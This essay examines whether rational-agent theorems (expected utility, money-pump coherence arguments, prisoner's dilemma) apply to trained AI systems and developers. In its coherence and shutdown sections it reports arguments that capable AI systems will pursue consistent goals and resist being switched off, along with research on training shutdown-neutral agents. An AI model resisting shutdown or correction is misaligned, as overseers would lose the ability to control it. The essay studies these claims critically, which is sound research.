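# Do results about rational agents apply to trained AI systems and the companies that build them?

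## What does a theorem about rational agents say, and when does it apply?

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent chooses between options, often without knowing exactly what each will lead to. Game theory extends it to cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. In both fields, an agent is anything a theorist treats as making choices, such as a person, a firm or a state. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to AI companies and to the trained systems they build, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from adjusting their weights on data or rewards, not from written rules. From such results people have concluded that a capable AI system will pursue some consistent objective and resist being switched off, and that AI developers will race each other even if all of them would rather go slower.

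Each of these conclusions rests on a theorem, and a theorem guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, applies to triangles with a right angle. A surveyor who finds that the sides of a triangular field do not fit the formula should conclude that the corner is not square, rather than that the theorem is false. Similarly, no experiment on a language model can refute a theorem of game theory, though it can show that the model does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, but the theorem is no longer evidence for it. An argument from rational agents to AI therefore consists of a proof, which is rarely disputed, and a claim that some real system or company meets the proof's assumptions.

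### Preferences and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent ranks, with higher numbers for things the agent prefers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 0, since both sets record the same ranking. Hausman stresses in *Philosophy of Economics* that utility is only a way of indicating how an agent ranks things, so it makes no sense to think of an agent as seeking utility. Maximising utility doesn't imply selfishness either, because a person who most prefers to give their money away maximises utility by doing so.

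When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the numbers matters. Expected utility is the average of the values an agent gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a coding system can hand in a working program now, which it values at 6, or attempt an improvement that yields 10 if it works and 0 if it breaks the program. If the attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 6, so an expected-utility maximiser tries it. If the chance is 0.5, the expected utility is only 5, so the maximiser hands in the working program.

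Why should an agent's choices follow averages of this kind at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a representation theorem, a proof that choices obey certain axioms exactly when maximising some objective describes them. Their axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the four in plain words, roughly as follows:

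- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences shift gradually with the probabilities, so that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same fixed chance of getting some third thing instead.

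The construction of the utility function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. For example, if the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, B has utility 0.7. Independence then allows B to be replaced by its equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, so an even chance of B or the worst outcome is equivalent to a 0.35 chance of the best. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility. Completeness and transitivity ensure that all these comparisons exist and are consistent.

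The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values. Unless the theorist restricts what counts as an outcome, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, including doing nothing at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples better, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else explains the data just as well. To predict behaviour from the theorem, one has to assume something about the agent's preferences.

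Completeness is the axiom that philosophers most readily give up. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedoms may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, and most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. Defenders of the axioms respond with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent would accept one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

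### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include whatever the players care about. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

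The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first known experiment with it in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story: a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does. To stay silent is to cooperate with the other prisoner, and to confess is to defect. With simple numbers, and Row's payoff first in each cell:

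| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other outcome at least one player gains by switching.

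The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument here only requires each player to know their own payoffs. This is far less than textbooks usually assume, which is that the players know each other to be rational, know that they know it, and so on. A small change to the table makes the argument require more. If Column's payoff for defecting alone falls from 3 to 1.5, Column now wants to match whatever Row does. Column will still defect, but only because Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row acts on them.

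*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on what players know that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. It calls a player rational if they maximise utility given their beliefs. If all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium almost by definition. Usually, though, each player has only a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities for what the others will do. With two players, if both know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, the conjectures form an equilibrium. With three or more, the players' probabilities must also differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary,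 because players can also "blunder", in the paper's word, into an equilibrium while knowing very little.

### What an application assumes

Suppose someone uses the table above to predict that two AI systems bargaining for different users will both defect, or that two companies deciding whether to hold back a risky product will both release it. The arithmetic takes a few lines. The prediction also takes for granted that:

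1. The players are the right ones. A company contains a board, managers and researchers who may want different things. A language model is one set of weights that runs as many thousands of separate conversations, and it is not obvious whether the player is the weights, a single conversation, or the character that the model plays in it.
2. The table lists the real options and outcomes. Give both players a way to walk away that leaves each with 1.5, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium, since either would sooner leave than take 1. Repetition changes the game too. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and they did not defect throughout. Nash pointed out that this was no evidence against defecting in a single round.
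3. Preferences are stable. If a system ranks the outcomes one way when the prompt labels the options "cooperate" and "defect", and another way when the labels are "A" and "B", no single table describes it.
4. Beliefs are accurate. In the version where Column wants to match Row, a Column who wrongly expects cooperation ends up with 0. Even in the plain dilemma a player has to be right about what its own actions lead to.
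5. The players choose best responses. An agent can understand the whole table and still take the worse option out of habit or error, or because a rule tells it to.
6. The players choose independently.
7. The players have common knowledge, or at least as much shared knowledge as the particular game calls for. The plain dilemma calls for none.

AI systems can violate independence in a way that people rarely do, because two copies of one model, given the same prompt, will tend to make the same choice. Let q be the probability that the other player's choice matches one's own. A player who cooperates then gets 2q on average, and one who defects gets q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so cooperators do better when q is above three quarters. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should count this correlation as a reason to cooperate, given that its choice does not cause the other's. Either way,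 someone predicting what two copies will do cannot assume that their choices are independent.

A prediction about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is most likely to fail because the payoff table misdescribes the situation. If the players, options and payoffs are right and the choices are independent, an agent needs very little sophistication to see that defecting gives it a higher payoff. In games with several equilibria, predictions depend much more on the players' beliefs. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, two players get 2 each if they both choose one option, 1 each if they both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach, or whether they will match at all.

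### Prediction, advice and limits

People use these theorems for different purposes, and the same evidence can count heavily against one use and hardly at all against another. Hausman observes that economists use the standard theory of choice both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how a rational person ought to choose. Suppose most subjects in a laboratory cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Either the prediction that people like them defect is wrong, or the experimenter had their payoffs wrong, since they may care about each other. The result doesn't count against the claim that an agent with exactly these payoffs ought to defect. Equally, even if that claim is sound advice, it gives no reason to expect that anyone follows it.

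Writers on AI often make a claim about a limit instead: as systems become more capable, they will make fewer mistakes, and their behaviour will approach that of the ideal agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. One current model that violates transitivity does not refute this. But the theorem does not cover how systems change as they improve, so the claim also requires that training, competition or the system's own reflection pushes it towards the axioms. The limit may also be out of reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute in a feasible amount of time choices that both maximise the function and obey the axioms. A claim about a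 limit is easiest to test when it implies a trend, for instance that each generation of models should break the axioms less often than the last.

### Friedman's "as if" defence

Perhaps the assumptions need not be true. The economist Milton Friedman argued this in a 1953 essay which, on Hausman's account, dominated mainstream economists' view of their own method for two generations. Friedman held that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Leaves grow on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, although leaves seek nothing. An expert billiard player makes shots as if solving equations that the player may never have seen. Firms behave as if they maximised expected returns, which Friedman expected partly because markets drive out firms that do not. On this view, a language model need only act as if it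 had preferences, whether or not it has them in any deep sense.

Friedman considered the circumstances in which a formula works to be part of the hypothesis itself. For example, the textbook formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a solid ball dropped from a roof, but a very inaccurate one for a feather at the same air pressure.

We also need a way to identify those circumstances before the theory fails in them. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, objects that the assumptions of economics are themselves testable, and that evidence about them is evidence about the theory. He compares this to buying a used car. Even a buyer who cares only about how the car will drive can learn from looking at the engine, which may reveal a fault that a road test missed. Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, finds the best illustration in Friedman's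 own later work. During the 1960s economists relied on the Phillips curve, which showed unemployment falling when inflation rose, and many thought that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The curve had predicted well, but in 1968 Friedman argued that it would break down, because it depended on workers mistaking higher wages for higher buying power, and they would stop making that mistake once they came to expect inflation. In the recession of 1973 to 1975 inflation and unemployment rose together. (Picchio acknowledges that some historians dispute parts of this story.) Friedman had based his argument on what individual people believed, which is the kind of evidence that his 1953 essay ruled out.

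This objection seems to me-free of any special pleading about economics, and it bites harder for AI.

An "as if" theory is safest to rely on where it has a long record of success and conditions stay the same. But people mostly want to apply theorems about rational agents to systems more capable than any yet built, in situations where nobody has tested them. Without test results, we have to rely more on evidence about what goes on inside these systems and how training produces it.

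### From *machina economicus* to language models

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*), described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called this synthetic agent *machina economicus* and suggested that, if researchers came close enough to building it, economic theory might fit AI systems better than it had ever fitted people. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that economics and AI share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others.

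This was a reasonable hope for much of the AI of that time, which was built differently from language models. A programmer who builds a route planner writes down what the planner should minimise, and the program searches for the route that minimises it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such systems often count as maximising a utility function, though a narrow one that stops mattering when the task ends.

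A developer starts with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for 0.5. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained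 on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

Nobody writes a utility function into the network at any stage. The penalty and the reward are numbers in the training program that govern how the weights change, and the finished model can run without them. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard form of training on human feedback can capture only transitive preferences. This is because a reward model gives each answer a single number, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The model trained on these scores may not have transitive preferences, though. Training could have given it something that works very much like a utility function, or a large collection of habits that scored well on the training questions but don't add up to a single ranking elsewhere.

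## Does the risk of exploitation make a trained system maximise expected utility?

A well-known argument holds that capable AI systems will not long keep a collection of habits that don't add up to a single ranking. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, applied the argument to systems of every design, from neural networks to theorem provers. He held that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation, meaning that it would lose resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off.

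Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same case with an example about trading fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have three more apples and just as many oranges, so we can tell she went wrong without knowing how much she likes oranges. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to her does strictly better. She lost apples because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate fits her choices.

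The argument, usually called the coherence argument, runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not accept sure losses, meaning results that are worse by their own preferences than something they could have had.
2. Only agents that behave as if they maximised expected utility avoid sure losses in every situation.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

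People who accept the conclusion often also infer that such systems will gather resources and resist being switched off, but that inference needs further premises. Premise 1 is a forecast about engineering, while premise 2 is supposed to be the mathematical part of the argument.

### Circular preferences

The case for premise 2 is strongest for agents whose preferences are circular. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by enough to pay one coin for the swap. It starts with A and 10 coins. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A and 7 coins. After two more rounds it has A and 1 coin. No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

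This agent considers each offer as if no other would follow. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the most thorough defence of such arguments, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that a money pump proves little unless the agent knows all the offers in advance, because anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. Suppose instead that the agent knows it will get exactly three offers. It can see that it would accept the last one, so taking B at the second step would leave it with A and three coins fewer. It would rather keep C, so it pays once and stops.

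Gustafsson shows that a different set of offers defeats this foresight. The agent again holds A, and the exploiter will leave as soon as it accepts any one of these:

1. Pay one coin and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, since it prefers C to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first it is choosing between B and A minus one coin, and it prefers A minus the coin. So it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson chains such offers together to get the agent to pay more than a million dollars.

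An agent might try to avoid exploitation by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson's reasoning treats such a resolution as irrelevant because it relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on its earlier plans or refusals. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this as the critical assumption and objects that it treats agents as if they had no memory. The objection has limited force for circular preferences, since an agent that has to keep overruling its own preferences to protect its money has some reason to change them. The assumption matters much more when the agent has no circular preferences but can't compare all its options.

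### Options that an agent cannot compare

Expected-utility maximisers satisfy completeness, which means that for any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent. Consider a coding system that compares programs on speed and readability, and prefers one to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Program A scores 8 for speed and 3 for readability. A-minus is slightly slower, at 7 and 3. B scores 3 and 8. The system prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them.

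A system may prefer A to A-minus but have no preference between B and either of them. Philosophers call the relation between A and B a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference. If a utility function described the system, having no preference would mean that B had the same number as both A and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have equal numbers, and the system would not prefer A. One way to detect a gap is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, whereas someone torn between two careers will probably still be torn if one pays a dollar more. This test reveals a gap only if the agent's other preferences meet certain conditions. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which ones, and conclude that such cases need not pose any problem for rational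 choice.

Suppose the coding system holds A and someone offers B in exchange. It does not prefer A to B, so it may accept. Then the same person offers A-minus for B, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, which is a sure loss.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, though, this one doesn't have to make the losing trade. It can follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it earlier turned down. If it has given up A for B, it will then refuse to trade B for A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It loses nothing by its own preferences when it refuses, since it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

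The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it looks ahead and it knows which offers are coming. If the rule made it pass over an option it preferred, that option would have to be worse than something it had already refused. By transitivity, the option it took instead would also be worse than the one it refused. The rule would exclude that option too, so the agent would take it only if every option left was worse than something it had refused. An agent that looks ahead would have avoided that position. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may lose through ignorance, but so may an expected-utility maximiser.

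### What the cited theorems establish

If that is right, premise 2 is false, although people have often presented it as a theorem. Yudkowsky, for example, writes of "a large family of coherence theorems". Critics have checked the theorems that defenders of the argument usually cite and found none that establishes the premise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has completeness as an axiom and doesn't involve losses. Leonard Savage's later theorem has the same structure, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. It considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails. If it buys both, it spends $1.30 and collects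 exactly one dollar however the coin lands. The agent should revise its probabilities, but the example doesn't show that it must be able to compare every pair of things it might want.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. Roughly, it shows that any policy for acting on observations is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't settle whether future AI systems will have complete preferences.

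Some defenders of the argument reply that people always drop some conditions when they put a theorem into plain English, so leaving out completeness is no great error. That would be fair if completeness were a technicality, but it is a large part of what the argument is meant to prove. Others have proved that if an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can leave it back where it started with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. The proof is short and correct, but it assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap can already compare all its options. Having no cycles is also a much weaker property than maximising expected utility.

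The most direct reply is that an exploiter can push an agent across the gaps in its preferences in whichever direction suits the exploiter, because the agent has no reason to object. *Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) takes a position of this kind. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that would not trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, and had seen nothing wrong with it, but he now concluded that "incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy". However, an agent with no preference between two options does not have to accept every trade between them. The rule about earlier refusals gives it a reason to decline the trades that would hurt it.

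### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson has a better argument, a series of offers in which an agent with gaps seems compelled to pay. Again the agent holds A and knows what is coming, and the exploiter leaves once it accepts an offer:

1. Pay one coin and keep A.
2. Pay two coins and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B less one coin.

Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, even if either is made better or worse by a coin or two. At the fourth offer, it could reasonably accept or refuse. So if it refuses the third offer, it may end up with B less a coin, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that it should be cautious and take B. At the second offer the agent is therefore choosing between B and A less two coins, and either is acceptable. By the same reasoning, refusing the first offer might leave it with A less two coins and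 can't lead to anything it prefers to A less one. A cautious agent therefore pays the coin at the first offer, though it could have kept A for free.

Gustafsson lists ten principles that the argument needs. Most of the dispute is about how the agent should regard its own later choices. An agent that follows the rule about earlier refusals knows that it will never take A minus two coins after turning down A minus one, so it can safely refuse the first offer without paying for protection against its own future choices. Gustafsson recognises that the argument would fail if it were irrational for the agent to break such a rule, but he rules this out by Decision-Tree Separability. He says that once A is out of reach, having given it up is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should matter.

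That may be right about rationality. People do waste more money trying to recover what they have lost, and ignoring the past is often sensible. But premise 1 is about what capable AI systems will do, and a system that keeps and consults a record of what it has refused avoids the loss, whether or not its reasons are rational. To predict that an AI system will have complete preferences, we would need to know that it will ignore this record, and being capable doesn't seem to imply that it will.

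A gap in the case for completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, which he establishes first. For continuity, he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that violates continuity might pay a coin to avoid some terrible outcome, whether the chance of it was one in ten or one in a billion. Paying when the chance is so small looks excessive, but the agent gets something it values each time, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

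### Does avoiding losses fill the gaps anyway?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalised the rule about earlier refusals and proved that it works. He was motivated by a proposal the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the same year for building AI systems that allow people to shut them down. The proposal relies on preferential gaps, and if gaps led to sure losses, a capable system might be expected to get rid of them.

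Petersen distinguishes between agents that are unexploitable, whose preferences can never force them into a sure loss, and agents that are opportunistic, which never accept a sure loss even when their preferences permit it. In his version of the rule, the agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, ruling out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that agents who follow this rule are both unexploitable and opportunistic, as long as their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For agents that reason backwards from their later choices, the result also holds under uncertainty, even when an agent's plans for what to do after an event affect how likely that event is.

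Even if the rule leaves gaps in the coding system's preferences, those gaps might stop affecting its choices. Once the system has swapped A for B, it refuses A-minus, just as if it had preferred B all along. After enough trades, its choices might look like those of an agent with complete preferences, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. He replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice doesn't change the fact that it could have gone either way. Petersen also proves limits on trammelling for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. It doesn't happen at all if no new options appear, and if they do, the number of options that the agent can't compare with each other sets a permanent limit on how far it can go.

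A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The objection is partly right, since someone who meets the mule halfway to the hay can predict its behaviour by supposing that it prefers hay. But the first moment is what matters for Thornley's purpose, because he needs a system that, when it makes its plans, has no preference about being shut down. The objection also fails as a defence of premise 2, because an agent that might have acted on any of several utility functions still doesn't maximise a single one, even if it avoids sure losses throughout.

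Philosophers have since studied how an agent with gaps in its preferences should rank gambles, where such agents do face awkward choices. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives a slightly improved B on heads and a slightly improved A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. Yet the second gamble gives even chances of the improved A and the improved B, while the first gives even chances of the ordinary versions. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), argue that the agent must prefer the second gamble. Lederman, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), considers the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to one of the other's. Complete preferences always satisfy this principle.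 If preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of options, the principle conflicts with independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

These results show that an agent with incomplete preferences has to give up some principle that sounds reasonable, but they don't show that the agent will lose money.

### A pressure towards coherence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that even if the conclusion were true, it would tell us very little. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so even a robot that lies twitching on the floor counts as a maximiser. The agent that paid three coins to get back to A may have wanted the round trip, in which case it was no more exploited than people who pay to fly to Paris and home again.

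Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it is still relevant because it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that an agent's internal workings matter. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, if the twitching robot has conflicting internal preferences and can notice and change them, its behaviour will change too, even if an observer could have explained the twitches neatly.

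Grace guesses that an agent which resolves such conflicts will usually become a less wasteful version of itself. If it used to trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then pursue its aims more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. This seems plausible for agents with such conflicts, but it assumes that the agent already has aims, and it doesn't establish how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

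The strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on the benefits and drawbacks of coherence for the system. An inconsistency does no harm unless somebody exploits it, and to do that they must know about it, want to profit from it and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation relies on other things, such as fraudsters' lies or the low wages that employers pay when they have no competitors. The victims would fare no better if their preferences satisfied every axiom. A developer who wants a trading system to stop losing money might do better to teach it more about the market than to make its preferences coherent.

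Perfect coherence also usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, as Yudkowsky accepts. He adds that people may be unable to find the inconsistencies that remain in a very capable system, in which case they could treat it as coherent. This is a reasonable conjecture about how people would fare in trades with such a system, but it doesn't give us a utility function for predicting the system's other behaviour. Premise 1 should therefore be weakened to the claim that inconsistencies will tend to disappear if they cause large losses in situations the system often meets.

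### What training would have to contain

The risk of exploitation can shape a neural network during training only if the network is trained against an exploiter or in an environment that has the same effect. The trades must be linked, so that a series of them can return the network to its starting position at a loss, and the training signal must reflect that loss. Ordinary language-model training mostly lacks these conditions.

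Pretraining involves no trades. The penalty depends only on how much probability the network assigned to the next token. If the text describes someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, the network lowers its penalty by accurately predicting that person's circular choices.

Training on human feedback does push towards completeness, but not because of exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers typically make people choose between two answers without letting them say that the two can't be compared. The paper considers this a basic flaw and warns that it may make a perfectly rational person look error-prone. The reward model then scores the answers, which makes any two comparable, but the language model trained on those scores may still have no settled preference between,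 say, finishing a user's project quickly and finishing it cheaply.

Reinforcement learning on longer tasks comes closer to the conditions of a money pump. If a model has to buy supplies and its score is the money left at the end, a cycle of three swaps that wastes three coins lowers the score, so training will discourage it. But if the swaps take place in three separate conversations, and a program scores each conversation by whether the user got what they asked for, each swap earns full marks and the lost coins don't affect any score.

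The loss must also be large enough to matter in training. Suppose such a cycle comes up in one training task out of 10,000 and the model loses 3 points each time, an average of 0.0003 points per task. If it also loses 5 points to careless arithmetic in one task out of ten, that averages 0.5 points per task, more than 1,600 times as much. Training will do far more to improve the arithmetic than to prevent the loss from the cycle.

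Even a model that constantly met exploiters could stop the recorded loss without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. It might learn to refuse a second trade with the same partner, or to remember what it had turned down. It might also drop its circular preferences about the goods in its training tasks but keep them about everything else. Some markets are also impossible to exploit, although no single utility function describes them.

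Developers can also deliberately train agents to have incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agents collect coins and can press a button that lengthens the game by delaying their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues designed a reward to produce agents that have preferences between games of the same length but none between games of different lengths. They score an agent as perfectly neutral if it is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and they judge its success at collecting coins against the most it could have collected in a game of that length. They conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. However, these agents are very different from language models, and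 choosing lengths at random could mean that an agent is indifferent between them, rather than that its preferences have a gap. An agent with a gap would go on choosing evenly after someone added a few coins to one of the lengths, whereas an indifferent agent would not. Still, the work illustrates that a reward can favour gaps as easily as a complete ranking, depending on what the developer chooses to reward.

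Pressure could also come from outside training, which is mainly what Omohundro had in mind. He recognised that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. He argued that a system able to redesign itself would look for every weakness it might have and remove those that were easy to fix. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for this to happen. The system must be able to detect an inconsistency in its preferences, which may be spread across many that it can't easily inspect. The likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention. The system must also respond by preferring to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences.

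A language model whose weights stay fixed while people use it fails the last condition. A system that designs the training of its successor might meet it, but would not necessarily prefer a coherent successor. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor would have to lack one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay a coin to give up C for A, which makes things worse by the designer's preferences.

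## Do language models choose as if they had a utility function?

A language model might maximise expected utility even if training doesn't force it to, and researchers can check by giving it choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is awkward to use here because it concerns preferences over every possible lottery, and an experimenter can collect only a finite number of answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, instead recommends theorems designed for finite data. Each gives a condition that a set of answers satisfies exactly when some objective explains them all. The experimenter can test this condition without knowing the right answers or what the model values.

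### Stated probabilities

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an agent's stated probabilities for a finite set of events obey the laws of probability exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 that it will stay dry. If the model buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60 and one that pays $1 if it stays dry for $0.50, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 either way, as in Yudkowsky's coin example. The total stake is $2, so the sure loss is 0.05 per unit staked.

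That number also measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. The nearest consistent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, and each differs from the model's answer by 0.05. In general, the largest sure loss per unit staked equals the size of the smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent, where a correction's size is its largest change to any one probability.

Some inconsistencies only appear when we compare several answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probability that a share's return would fall within various ranges, measured in standard deviations. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. Someone who bets on the two narrow ranges and against the wide one, with a third of the stake on each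 bet, gains about 0.011 per unit staked whatever the share does.

### Choices from budgets

A similar test exists for preferences. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a model with 10 to spend buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Later the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Prices (apples, pears) | Cost of 2 apples, 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples, 2 pears | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
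| 1, 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 apples, 4 pears |
| 2, 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 apples, 2 pears |

Both times, the model spent 10 on one bundle when it could have bought the other for 8. If it always prefers more fruit to less, the first purchase implies that it prefers the bundle with more pears and the second implies that it prefers the bundle with more apples, so no utility function can fit both purchases.

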